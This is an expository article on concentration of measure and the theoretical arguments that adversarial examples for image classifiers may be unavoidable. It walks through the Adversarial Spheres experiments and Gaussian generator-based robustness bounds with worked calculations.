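# Concentration of measure and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

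## Adversarial examples and concentration of measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The familiar cases are photographs. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) shows a picture of a peacock that an image-recognition network labels correctly, beside an altered copy that looks the same to the eye but that the network labels a scorpion. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) dates the first such demonstrations to 2013. Researchers then proposed a long series of defences, and new attacks quickly broke most of them. By 2018 several groups were asking whether any classifier could resist these attacks, or whether something about the data rules it out.

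Some researchers have used a geometric phenomenon called concentration of measure to argue that adversarial examples may be inevitable. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that takes up a fair share of the space lies within a short distance of nearly every point. Paul Lévy found this on the sphere, and Vitali Milman turned it into a general method in the early 1970s. If a classifier's inputs come from such a space and the ones it mislabels take up a fair share of it, nearly every input is close to a mistake, even if the classifier labels most inputs correctly.

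### How large is a small perturbation?

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so every image is a point in a cube with n = 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation is the difference between two points in this cube, and its size depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ0 distance is the number of entries that differ, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

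For scale, the longest diagonal of the cube has ℓ2 length √n, about 55 for CIFAR-10. An image whose entries have a root mean square of one half has length 28. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) gives √(n/6) as the typical distance between two random points in the cube, which is about 23 for CIFAR-10. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets every entry change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who changes every entry by the full 8 steps moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, or 6% of the length of the image with length 28.

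Perturbations to images of different sizes can be compared by their mean squared error per pixel, γ = ε²/n, where ε is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues use ε = 10 as an illustration. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 entries, a perturbation of this length shifts a typical entry by 6 or 7 steps out of 255, which few people would notice. In a CIFAR-10 image, it shifts a typical entry by 46 steps, and almost anyone would notice. If γ stays fixed as the resolution rises, ε grows like √n, so a theorem that keeps ε constant as n grows is much stronger than one that keeps only γ constant.

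### Three definitions

A classifier f predicts a label for each input, and the ground truth c gives the correct label. An attacker moves an input x to a nearby x′. For x′ to count as an adversarial example, f(x′) must differ from a reference label, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that published papers used three different reference labels.

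| Definition | x′ counts if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Change of prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | the classifier changes its answer |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the classifier is wrong about the new input |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | the classifier fails to recover the original's true label |

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region version because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that the classifier mislabels x′. All three agree if the classifier labels the original correctly, f(x) = c(x), and the perturbation is too small to change the true label, c(x′) = c(x). The second condition alone makes the error-region and corrupted-instance versions equivalent. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate image classifier and changes that people cannot see. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel,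 Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore regard the three versions as almost equivalent in practice.

The definitions give different results in theorems about every possible classifier, as a perfect classifier shows. If f equals c everywhere, the error region is empty, so no perturbation can land in it, and the adversarial risk (the probability that an input has an adversarial example within distance ε) is zero under the second definition. But f still has to switch labels somewhere. Bastounis and colleagues take random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with the northern hemisphere as class A and the southern as class B, and a classifier that applies exactly this rule. Nearly all the points lie close to the equator, so a small push carries a typical point across it. The prediction and the true label change together, so the classifier has made no error, yet it is extremely vulnerable under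 the first and third definitions.

This has an awkward consequence for results that use the change-of-prediction definition, such as those in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). A proof that every classifier changes its answer under small perturbations also applies to the ground-truth classifier. So if the true labels of photographs don't change under such perturbations, photographs must violate one of the proof's assumptions.

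An input can also be far from a change of prediction but close to an error. Diochnos and colleagues analyze a case where inputs are random strings of bits and a rule labels a string positive when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 4 particular bits to be 1, while the classifier has learned to require those 4 and 96 others. In a random string, about 50 of the 100 bits are 0, and an attacker must flip all of them to change the classifier's answer from negative to positive. By their formulas, the average distance to a change of prediction is 50 bits, which makes the classifier look very robust. But flipping the roughly two zeros among the 4 bits in the true rule makes the string truly positive while the classifier still answers negative. The average distance to the error region is at most 5 bits.

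### The ε-expansion and the concentration function

The measure of a set A, written μ(A), is the probability that a random input falls in A. The measure of the error region is the clean error, the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs. The ε-expansion of A, written A_ε, is the set of all points within distance ε of A. An input has an adversarial example within ε, in the error-region sense, exactly when it lies in the ε-expansion of the error region. The adversarial risk is therefore the measure of that expansion, as *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) defines it.

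How small can the expansion be? That depends on the shape of the set, and the concentration function records the worst case. In the form that Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, use, it is

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ α },

the smallest measure that an ε-expansion can have when the set itself has measure at least α. (The infimum, inf, is the minimum, or the limiting value if no set attains it.) A classifier with clean error α has adversarial risk at least h(α, ε), whatever its error region looks like and however anyone trained it. The older mathematical convention fixes α at 1/2 and records the part left uncovered, 1 − h(1/2, ε), so that in the older books a small value means strong concentration.

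A space is concentrated if h(α, ε) is close to 1 for moderate α and small ε. The same function applies to changes of prediction, but with a different set. If a classifier labels less than half of the space "cat", the region with other labels has measure above one half, and in a concentrated space its ε-expansion contains nearly all the points labeled "cat".

### The sphere and Gaussian space

Calculating h requires finding the set that expands least, which can be done with an isoperimetric inequality. In the ancient version, the ball has the smallest surface area among all shapes of a given volume. In Lévy's version for the sphere, spherical caps (the pieces sliced off by a flat cut) have the smallest ε-expansion among all subsets of a given measure.

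That reduces the problem to caps, and for a half sphere Vershynin and Needell (2006), in *Non-Asymptotic Theory of Random Matrices*, bound the expansion in a few lines. Take the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and expand the southern half by a small ε. What remains uncovered is a northern cap, consisting of the points at height greater than about ε above the equator. Join every point of this cap to the centre of the sphere. The cone that results takes up the same share of the solid ball as the cap does of the surface. But the cone fits inside a smaller ball, with its centre at height ε and radius √(1 − ε²), and that ball has only (1 − ε²)^(n/2) of the full volume, which is at most e^(−nε²/2). Since no set of measure one half expands less than the half sphere,

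μ(A) ≥ 1/2 implies μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − e^(−nε²/2).

The dimension n sits in the exponent, and everything else follows from that.

Gaussian space is the other standard setting. Its points are lists of n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(a) be the probability that one such number is below a. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 and Borell in 1975, is exact:

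if μ(A) = Φ(a), then μ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε).

Here the extremal sets are half-spaces, which consist of all the points on one side of a flat boundary. They give equality because the half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most a has measure Φ(a), and expanding it by ε moves the boundary to a + ε, so the expanded set has measure Φ(a + ε).

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of Gaussian inputs. Since 1% is Φ(−2.33), a distance of 2.33 is enough to put half of all inputs within reach of an error, and a distance of 4.65 is enough for 99%. These distances are the same in any number of dimensions n, but they become smaller relative to the inputs as n grows. Fawzi and colleagues note that the typical length of a Gaussian vector lies between √(n − 1) and √n. In 3 dimensions that is less than 2, so a move of 2.33 is longer than the typical vector. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 55, and a move of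 4.65 is about 8% of it. The same effect occurs on the sphere, where the radius is fixed at 1 and the necessary distance shrinks like 1/√n.

### A half sphere in 3 and in 3,072 dimensions

If the southern half of a sphere of radius 1 is expanded by 0.1, it covers about 55% of the surface in 3 dimensions. By a result of Archimedes, the height of a random point on an ordinary sphere is uniform between −1 and 1, so a strip of height 0.1 adds 5%. The same expansion covers 84% in 100 dimensions and 99.7% in 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. In 3,072 dimensions, the bound that Shafahi and colleagues quote leaves at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the sphere uncovered, and the exact fraction is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

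This is because a single coordinate of a point on a high-dimensional sphere is almost always tiny. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry each square averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in 3 dimensions, where a step of 0.1 is small by comparison, but only 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, so the point lies outside the expanded half sphere only if that coordinate exceeds 0.1, which is more than five times its typical size in 3,072 dimensions.

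Bastounis and colleagues get most of this result from a cruder argument using Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can exceed its average by a large factor. The squared height averages 1/3,072, so it can exceed 0.01 for at most 3.3% of points. Half of those points are in the southern hemisphere, which is already covered, so under 2% of all points are left uncovered. The only property of the sphere's shape that this argument uses is its symmetry.

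This holds for any half sphere. Nearly all of the points lie close to every equator, which is impossible to picture on a globe. It also matters little whether one measures distance along the surface or straight through the interior, since at a distance of 0.1 the two differ by less than a tenth of a percent.

### Two meanings of "concentrated"

The literature uses "concentrated" in two nearly opposite senses. In the sense used above, a space is concentrated if small expansions of moderate sets cover almost all of it. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) instead call a distribution concentrated if most of its probability lies in a very small volume, meaning that some set has probability at least 1 − δ but volume at most C·e^(−nε) for a constant C. Shafahi and colleagues also use this second sense when they exempt classes that are too concentrated from their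 theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using "localized" for the second sense.

Concentration in the first sense makes adversarial examples unavoidable for a classifier that errs at all, whereas concentration in the second sense, localization, is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, by a theorem of Pal and colleagues. A distribution can be concentrated in both senses. If all the data sat inside one ball of diameter less than ε, the distribution would be localized, but every point would lie within ε of every other, and so within ε of any error. Localization helps only when the classes occupy different small regions with some distance between them.

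### The form of an inevitability claim

Every claim that adversarial examples are inevitable combines an assumption about the data with an assumption about the classifier to reach a conclusion about distance. For example, suppose the data are uniform on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions and the classifier mislabels at least 1% of them. Then more than 99.9% of the data lie within 0.1 of a mislabelled point. This figure comes from expanding a spherical cap of measure 1%, which by Lévy's inequality is the possible error region with the fewest points within that distance.

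The theorems usually assume little about the classifier, for example that it has some minimum clean error or that no class takes up more than half of the space. They depend mainly on the assumption about the data, which varies from one theorem to the next. The data may be Gaussian vectors that a smooth function turns into images, may come from sequences of ever more concentrated spaces called Lévy families, or may form classes spread widely enough over the cube of pixel values, which has its own expansion inequality. The theorems establish only that a nearby error exists, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it may still be computationally infeasible. They also concede that their bounds, like the others proved by 2018, cover only particular distributions, which do not include those that generate images and voices.

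## January 2018: two concentric spheres

In January 2018 a group at Google Brain proposed that the geometry of high-dimensional data might by itself produce adversarial examples. Other researchers had already suggested that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, that weight matrices amplify small changes, or that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the part of the input space where real data occur. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the geometric explanation in *Adversarial Spheres*, using artificial data simple enough for exact mathematics. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace explanations based on high-dimensional geometry back to this work.

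### The task

The classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere and is drawn uniformly from that sphere. To draw a point, one generates n independent standard normal numbers, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and multiplies it by 1.3 if the point belongs on the outer sphere. Most of the experiments used n = 500.

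Someone who knew how the data were generated could classify every input correctly by checking whether its distance from the center was above or below 1.15, halfway between the two radii. This rule leaves a margin of 0.15 on each side, which doesn't shrink as n grows. But the networks received only the coordinates and labels, and had to learn the rule from examples.

A point's distance from the centre determines its true label, whereas with photographs a person has to judge whether a perturbation has changed the label. Any misclassified point on either sphere is therefore an adversarial example in the error-region sense if it lies close to an ordinary input. The experimenter can also generate unlimited data and choose the dimension. Gilmer and colleagues concede that the radius of 1.3 was a bit arbitrary, and they did not explore how the results depend on it.

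### Errors that 20 million samples missed

The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each (a ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise). Gilmer and colleagues trained it for a million steps, using 50 new points at each step, for a total of 50 million. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and saw no errors. The true error rate on a given sphere could still be above zero, but with 95% confidence it is below about 3 in 10 million.

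So they searched for errors deliberately. The search starts at a random data point and takes a small step that raises the network's confidence in the wrong answer. It then rescales the result to the original length, which puts it back on the sphere, and repeats. The true label depends only on length, so rescaling preserves it, and because the data are uniform on the sphere, the end point is as probable an input as the starting point. The search found errors, and the mean distance from a starting point to the nearest one was 0.18, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

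These errors lie exactly on the data manifold, so the off-manifold explanation can't account for them, though it does fit other errors the network makes. When Gilmer and colleagues let the search leave the inner sphere and enter the gap between the two, the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer sphere was only 0.08 away on average, about half the distance to the ideal boundary. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) builds a theory around off-manifold errors. If data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, many directions lead off the surface, and a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just beside it. The sphere is a poor test of that theory because in 500 dimensions it is a 499-dimensional surface, and only one direction leads off it.

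Two-dimensional slices through the input space help explain how 20 million samples missed errors that were so close. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary nearly coincides with the ideal circle of radius 1.15. In a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network mislabels the entire outer circle. But a random point in 500 dimensions almost never falls near such a slice, because it has only a tiny component along any two given directions.

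The effect disappears in low dimensions. The same kind of network, trained on only 100 points in 2 dimensions, made no visible errors on either circle. About 60 was the highest dimension in which Gilmer and colleagues could train a ReLU network and then find no errors by searching.

### A network simple enough to solve

It is hard to say much about the boundary of a ReLU network, so Gilmer and colleagues turned to one with a formula. Their "quadratic network" has a single hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and its output is the sum of these squares, multiplied by one number and shifted by another. After a suitable rotation of the axes, which leaves the spheres unchanged, the output becomes

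α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² − 1,

where z is the rotated input and the coefficients α depend on the learned weights. A positive output means "outer sphere". The boundary is therefore an ellipsoid, and the network is perfect exactly when this ellipsoid fits between the two spheres.

Errors exist if and only if at least one coefficient αᵢ lies outside the range from 1/1.69, or about 0.59, to 1. The point at distance 1 along the i-th axis belongs to the inner sphere and its weighted sum is αᵢ, so αᵢ must not exceed 1. The point at distance 1.3 along the same axis belongs to the outer sphere and its sum is 1.69αᵢ, so αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69. The sum for any other point is a weighted average of the axis values for its sphere, so if those points are classified correctly, every other point is too.

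Gilmer and colleagues trained this network with 1,000 hidden units on the same unlimited stream of data, and it reached a perfect solution. All 500 coefficients were in the range, so there were no adversarial examples to find. With a fixed training set of a million points the outcome was different. The network again made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, but 394 of its 500 coefficients were out of range. The estimated error rate was about 10⁻¹¹. (These are the figures that go with the paper's histogram of the coefficients; the text of the September 2018 revision gives a lower count.)

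It may seem odd that a network can have four fifths of its coefficients wrong and almost never err. The reason is that a typical input spreads its length over all the axes. Each zᵢ² is around 1/500 on the inner sphere, so the weighted sum is close to the plain average of the coefficients, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. To estimate the error rate, write the random point as a list of independent standard normal numbers uᵢ divided by its length. The network errs on the inner sphere when

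Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0.

This sum has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². With hundreds of terms it is roughly normal, so the error rate is about Φ(m/s), where m is negative for any sensible network.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 250 coefficients equal 1.1 and the other 250 equal 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. On the inner sphere m = 25 − 125 = −100 and s = √130, or about 11.4, so an error must be nearly nine standard deviations from the mean. The estimated error rate is below 10⁻¹⁸, and the same calculation gives an even lower rate on the outer sphere. Yet a typical inner point is close to an error. Half of its squared length is on the axes with coefficient 1.1, which gives a weighted sum of 0.8. Raising that share to five sixths brings the sum to 1 and takes a move of only about 0.36, a quarter of the distance between two random points.

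Gilmer and colleagues warn that the normal approximation may be inaccurate so far out in the tail, but they found that it closely matched the measured error rate wherever errors were frequent enough to count.

In another experiment, the researchers started the network with parameters that made no errors and continued training on a fixed sample. The average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had reappeared. Training minimises the average loss, and errors this rare add almost nothing to it.

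A network's size affects its errors, as does its training data. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units must have a coefficient of zero on at least half of the axes, so it cannot be perfect. A trained network of this kind still had estimated error rates of only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. A network may therefore need to be much larger to make no errors than to make almost none, which is one reason near-perfect test results don't guarantee robustness.

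### How far away can the errors be?

The paper's main theorem applies to every classifier, whatever its architecture. Let E be the classifier's error region on the inner sphere, with measure μ at most one half. The theorem gives an upper bound on the mean distance from a random point of the sphere to the nearest point of E.

The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds ε. Here that probability is 1 − μ(E_ε), so

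mean distance to E = ∫₀^∞ (1 − μ(E_ε)) dε.

Lévy's inequality establishes that no set expands less than a cap of the same measure. Replacing E by a cap of the same measure therefore makes the integrand as large as possible at every ε, so the cap has the greatest mean distance among all error regions of measure μ. *Adversarial Spheres* takes the inequality from Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman's *The Dimension of Almost Spherical Sections of Convex Bodies* (1977), and *Rearrangements and infimum convolutions* (2025) gives it in exact form.

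The remaining step is to calculate that distance. A cap consists of the points whose first coordinate x₁ exceeds some height t. In high dimensions x₁ is very nearly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the cap has measure μ when

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

A point at height x₁ below t has to climb by t − x₁ to reach the cap, which is accurate enough when the heights are small. Since x₁ averages zero, the mean climb is close to t itself. The approximation treats the few points already inside the cap as having a negative distance instead of zero, which hardly matters if μ is small. So for any classifier

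mean distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this formula with the distances from a million random points to caps and found a close match. The formula is inaccurate near μ = 1/2, where it gives zero although the true mean is about 0.4/√n. Their proof contains an extra factor of √2, but the theorem holds only up to a constant, and their plotted curve omits the factor.

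At n = 500, √n is about 22.4. A classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere has a mean distance to the nearest error of at most 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. With an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is 5.20/22.4, or 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore raises the limit to a little more than twice its original value. Doubling the limit would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, and tripling it would require about 1.5 in a trillion.

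For this dataset, then, explaining why a classifier is vulnerable means explaining why it makes any errors. Later in 2018, other researchers proved a similar result for every concentrated space.

### How trained networks compare with the limit

Networks could do much worse than the best possible case if their errors were scattered in small patches all over the sphere, which would put them much closer to typical points than a single cap of the same measure. Gilmer and colleagues checked this in 500 dimensions with three architectures: the small ReLU network, the quadratic network, and a ReLU network with 8 layers of 2,000 units and over 29 million parameters. They trained each on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 and an unlimited number of points, and measured it several times during training. They estimated the error rate from 100,000 random samples, and the mean distance to the nearest error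 by searching along the sphere from 100 random points.

The results lay close to the theoretical curve for all three architectures. A few networks appeared slightly better than optimal, which is impossible. Gilmer and colleagues attributed this to noise in the estimates and to the search not always finding the nearest error. The good fit is not too surprising for the quadratic network, because its error region on the inner sphere is the part that lies outside an ellipsoid. Gilmer and colleagues had less reason to expect a good fit for the large ReLU network. In this range of error rates, the networks were about as robust as their accuracy allowed, so a defence that did not change the error rate could not have achieved much.

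The comparison covers only networks whose errors show up in 100,000 samples. The fit may be looser for more accurate networks, as the first ReLU network suggests. Its error rate was below 3 in 10 million, so a cap-shaped error region would be at a mean distance of at least 0.22, but the search found errors at 0.18.

### Robust classifiers for the same data

The theorem gives no bound when μ is zero. In the error-region sense, an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples on the concentric spheres, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that it does. The rule that compares the length with 1.15 makes no errors, and the quadratic network made none after training on unlimited data. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), which uses the same spheres as a test case, also points out that the two classes are perfectly separable. An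 optimal classifier does have a boundary 0.15 from every data point, but crossing it leads into the gap between the spheres, where no data occur.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes another robust solution. The method links any two data points that are closer than some threshold and computes features from the network of links. It suits the two spheres because, in high dimensions, nearly all pairs of inner points are about 1.41 apart, nearly all pairs with one point on each sphere are about 1.64 apart, and nearly all pairs of outer points are about 1.84 apart. A threshold of about 1.5 links most inner points to one another and leaves the outer ones mostly isolated, and perturbing a point changes its distance to any other point by at most the size of the perturbation. The method can exploit these predictable distances, which result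 from the same concentration that puts errors close by.

A nearby error is not always easy for an attacker to find. The search in *Adversarial Spheres* follows the network's gradients, so it needs access to the weights. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) considers attackers who can only query the classifier. It derives a robustness guarantee for quadratic networks on the two spheres, and this guarantee improves as the networks become more accurate.

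### A half-space in the space of digits

Gilmer and colleagues did not claim that photographs behave like spheres. In an appendix to the revised paper, they looked for a counterexample in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The theorem for the sphere holds for every possible error region of a given measure, so a single set that contains 1% of the images and is far from most of the others would rule out an equally strong theorem for digits.

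Gilmer and colleagues confined the search to half-spaces, because on the sphere the extremal sets are half-spaces intersected with the surface. The direction of the flat boundary makes no difference on a sphere, which looks the same from every side, but it matters a great deal for digits. Principal component analysis sorts the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them, and in MNIST the first 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation. They chose the direction with the most variation and placed the boundary so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. On the separate test images, the half-space had measure 0.01 and the mean distance to it was 6.59.

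A mean distance of 6.59 at 1% error is very large by the standards of the sphere theorem. If images were uniform on a sphere in 784 dimensions, the sphere would need a radius of about 79 to allow that distance, but the longest diagonal of the cube of pixel values is only 28. A half-space along a direction with little variation had a smaller measure, 0.0001, yet the mean distance to it was only 0.084. The distance from typical digits to an error region therefore depends on much more than the region's measure.

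Trained networks were far from the limit set by the first half-space. An ordinary convolutional network (the usual type for images) had an error rate of 0.007 and a mean distance of 1.3, about a fifth of 6.59. This left plenty of room to push errors farther away without lowering the error rate, whereas on the two spheres a substantial increase in distance required fewer errors. Another group had already used some of that room by training a network on adversarial examples. Its error rate was twice as high, at 0.014, and its estimated mean distance was 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller, since attacks can miss the nearest error, though attempts to refute the network's robustness had failed up to then.

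The sphere theorem assumes that data is spread evenly in all directions, but MNIST is stretched along a few of them, so the theorem can't be applied to digits just by plugging in the number of pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible. It adds that none of the usual distances exactly matches human perception.

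The half-space is limited evidence, because nobody has trained a classifier that mislabels exactly the images beyond it. The error regions of real networks might all expand much faster, and Gilmer and colleagues suggested looking for a stronger bound that covers only those regions. Between 2019 and 2021, other groups worked on the more basic problem of estimating, from samples of images, how slowly a set of given measure can expand.

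## 2018 to 2020: images drawn from a smooth generator

A generator is a function that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. Photographs and digits are not spread evenly over a sphere, but latent vectors usually have a distribution almost as simple. If the numbers are independent and normal, the isoperimetric inequality for their distribution is exact. In 2018 Fawzi and colleagues used this inequality to derive an upper bound on the robustness of any classifier of the generated images.

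### The assumption about images

The generator takes a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers and produces an image g(z). The best-known generators at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A typical GAN used d = 100.

The theorems also require g to be smooth, meaning that a small change in z can't change the image much. In the simplest version g is Lipschitz:

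‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖,

so moving the latent vector a distance of 1 moves the image at most L. Fawzi and colleagues prove their results for a weaker condition, which replaces L‖z − z′‖ by any increasing function of the distance. That function may be positive even at distance zero, which allows for images that fall into disconnected groups.

Smoothness is a natural assumption because people who build generators try to achieve it. They often show a series of images made from latent vectors along a straight line, and take gradual changes as a sign that the generator has learned something real about the images.

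### The proof

The theorem uses the change-of-prediction definition, so it needs neither true labels nor errors. Take any classifier f.

The proof begins by using the classifier f to divide the latent space by label. For each label i, let Bᵢ be the set of latent vectors whose images f assigns to label i. The measure of Bᵢ is pᵢ, the share of generated images with that label.

The next step applies the Gaussian inequality to everything outside Bᵢ. This set has measure 1 − pᵢ, which can be written as Φ(aᵢ). Expanding it by a distance t gives a set of measure at least Φ(aᵢ + t). Removing the original set leaves the vectors in Bᵢ that are within t of a vector with another label, and these have measure at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).

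Finally, return to the images. If z is within t of a vector z′ with another label, then g(z′) is within Lt of g(z), and f labels the two images differently. The sets Bᵢ don't overlap, so their contributions add up:

P(some image within Lt has a different label) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ)].

With two equally common labels, both aᵢ are zero and the sum is 2Φ(t) − 1. At t = 2 this is 95%, so a perturbation of length 2L is enough to change the label of at least 95% of images. The figure is at least as high for any number of labels, provided none covers more than half of the images. Fawzi and colleagues also give a looser but simpler formula, 1 − √(π/2)·e^(−t²/2), which gives 83% at t = 2.

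### How small is 2L?

Whether a perturbation of length 2L is small depends on the length of the image. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. A perturbation of length 2L is then about 2L/√d of a typical image's length, regardless of the number of pixels. If L = 1 after the rescaling, that is 20% for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

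"Smooth and high-dimensional" means that L is small compared with the length of a typical image. The latent dimension matters only through this comparison. For example, adding 9,900 latent numbers that the generator ignores would raise d from 100 to 10,000 without changing any image. The rescaled L would rise from 1 to 10, but the perturbation would still be 20% of the image's length.

The limit gets stricter as the number of labels grows, because more labels mean more boundaries, but the effect is only logarithmic. With two equally common labels, half of all latent vectors are within 0.67 of a change of label. With ten labels the distance is 0.36, and with a thousand it is 0.20.

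The theorem can't be improved without further assumptions. If the smoothness condition holds with equality and the classifier splits latent space into two half-spaces, the sum is exactly the share of images whose label can be changed by a perturbation of the given size. Classifiers with other boundaries are less robust, sometimes far less. The paper gives the example of a checkerboard that fills latent space with cells of side 1 and gives neighbouring cells opposite labels. In 100 dimensions, a latent move of 0.05 can change the label of at least 99% of points on the checkerboard, compared with 4% for a half-space. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier should have boundaries that are flat in latent space, although they may look very crooked in pixel space.

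### Perturbations off the data distribution

The perturbed image in the proof is one the generator could have produced. Real attackers can change pixels however they like, so the nearest image that the classifier labels differently may be much closer to the original. Could one prove a much stricter limit for unrestricted attacks?

For some classifiers, letting the attacker use images the generator cannot make reduces the smallest successful change by at most half. Given a classifier f, Fawzi and colleagues build another that replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can make and then applies f. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x to x′ and the new classifier changes its answer. Let y be the generated image nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, y is no farther from x′ than x is. The distance from x to y is therefore at most twice the distance from x to x′,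 and f gives x and y different labels. So if every generated image that f labels differently from x is at least r away from x, an unrestricted attacker must move x by at least r/2 to fool the new classifier.

This construction is also a defence. Fawzi and colleagues cite Defense-GAN as a successful use of it, but Shafahi and colleagues list Defense-GAN among the defences that attackers had broken by the end of 2018. The theorem assumes that the classifier always finds the nearest generated image, which is itself a hard search problem.

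### Transfer and imperfect generators

Attackers have often found that a perturbation made for one network also fools another. The same proof gives a reason. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, as they must if each errs on at most δ/2. For each label, consider the region where neither classifier gives that label. If the labels are not too unbalanced, this region covers at least half of latent space, so its expansion covers most of the rest. Subtracting the images on which the classifiers disagree leaves a share of at least

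1 − √(π/2)·e^(−t²/2) − 2δ

for which one perturbation of length Lt changes both answers. If each classifier errs on 2.5% of images, δ is 5%, and a perturbation of length 2L works on at least 73%. The two classifiers need not agree on the new label.

A fourth theorem doesn't require the generator to match the data perfectly. It measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one has to move the generated images to turn their distribution into the real one. If this distance is δ, the mean distance from a real image to a change of label is at most 0.80L + δ for two equally common labels, and 0.47L + δ for ten. The theorem is therefore useful only if δ is much smaller than the length of a typical image.

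### Tests on house numbers and small photographs

Fawzi and colleagues trained one DCGAN, with d = 100, on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, and another on CIFAR-10. They then attacked several classifiers. The table gives distances as fractions of the average length of an image or latent vector. Each is a 25th percentile, so a quarter of the images are at least this close to a change of label.

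| | Error rate | In latent space | To a generated image | To any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: theoretical limit** | | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LeNet, 2 layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: theoretical limit** | | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
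| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

For ten equally common labels, the sum in the theorem reaches one quarter at t = 0.158. Dividing this by 10, the average length of a latent vector, gives the latent limit of 0.016.

On CIFAR-10, the limits imply that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by perturbations of at most a tenth of the image's norm. Existing networks are far less robust than the limits allow, by a factor of 26 for ResNet-101 on SVHN and a factor of 50 for the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

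The columns show roughly where the factor of 26 comes from. In latent space, where smoothness plays no part, ResNet-101 is within a factor of 2.4 of the limit. Moving from latent vectors to generated images contributes another factor of about 5, because the proof assumes that every latent move changes the image as much as the worst move, whereas a generator may change the image a lot in one direction and hardly at all in most others. The last factor of about 2 comes from allowing perturbed images that the generator can't make.

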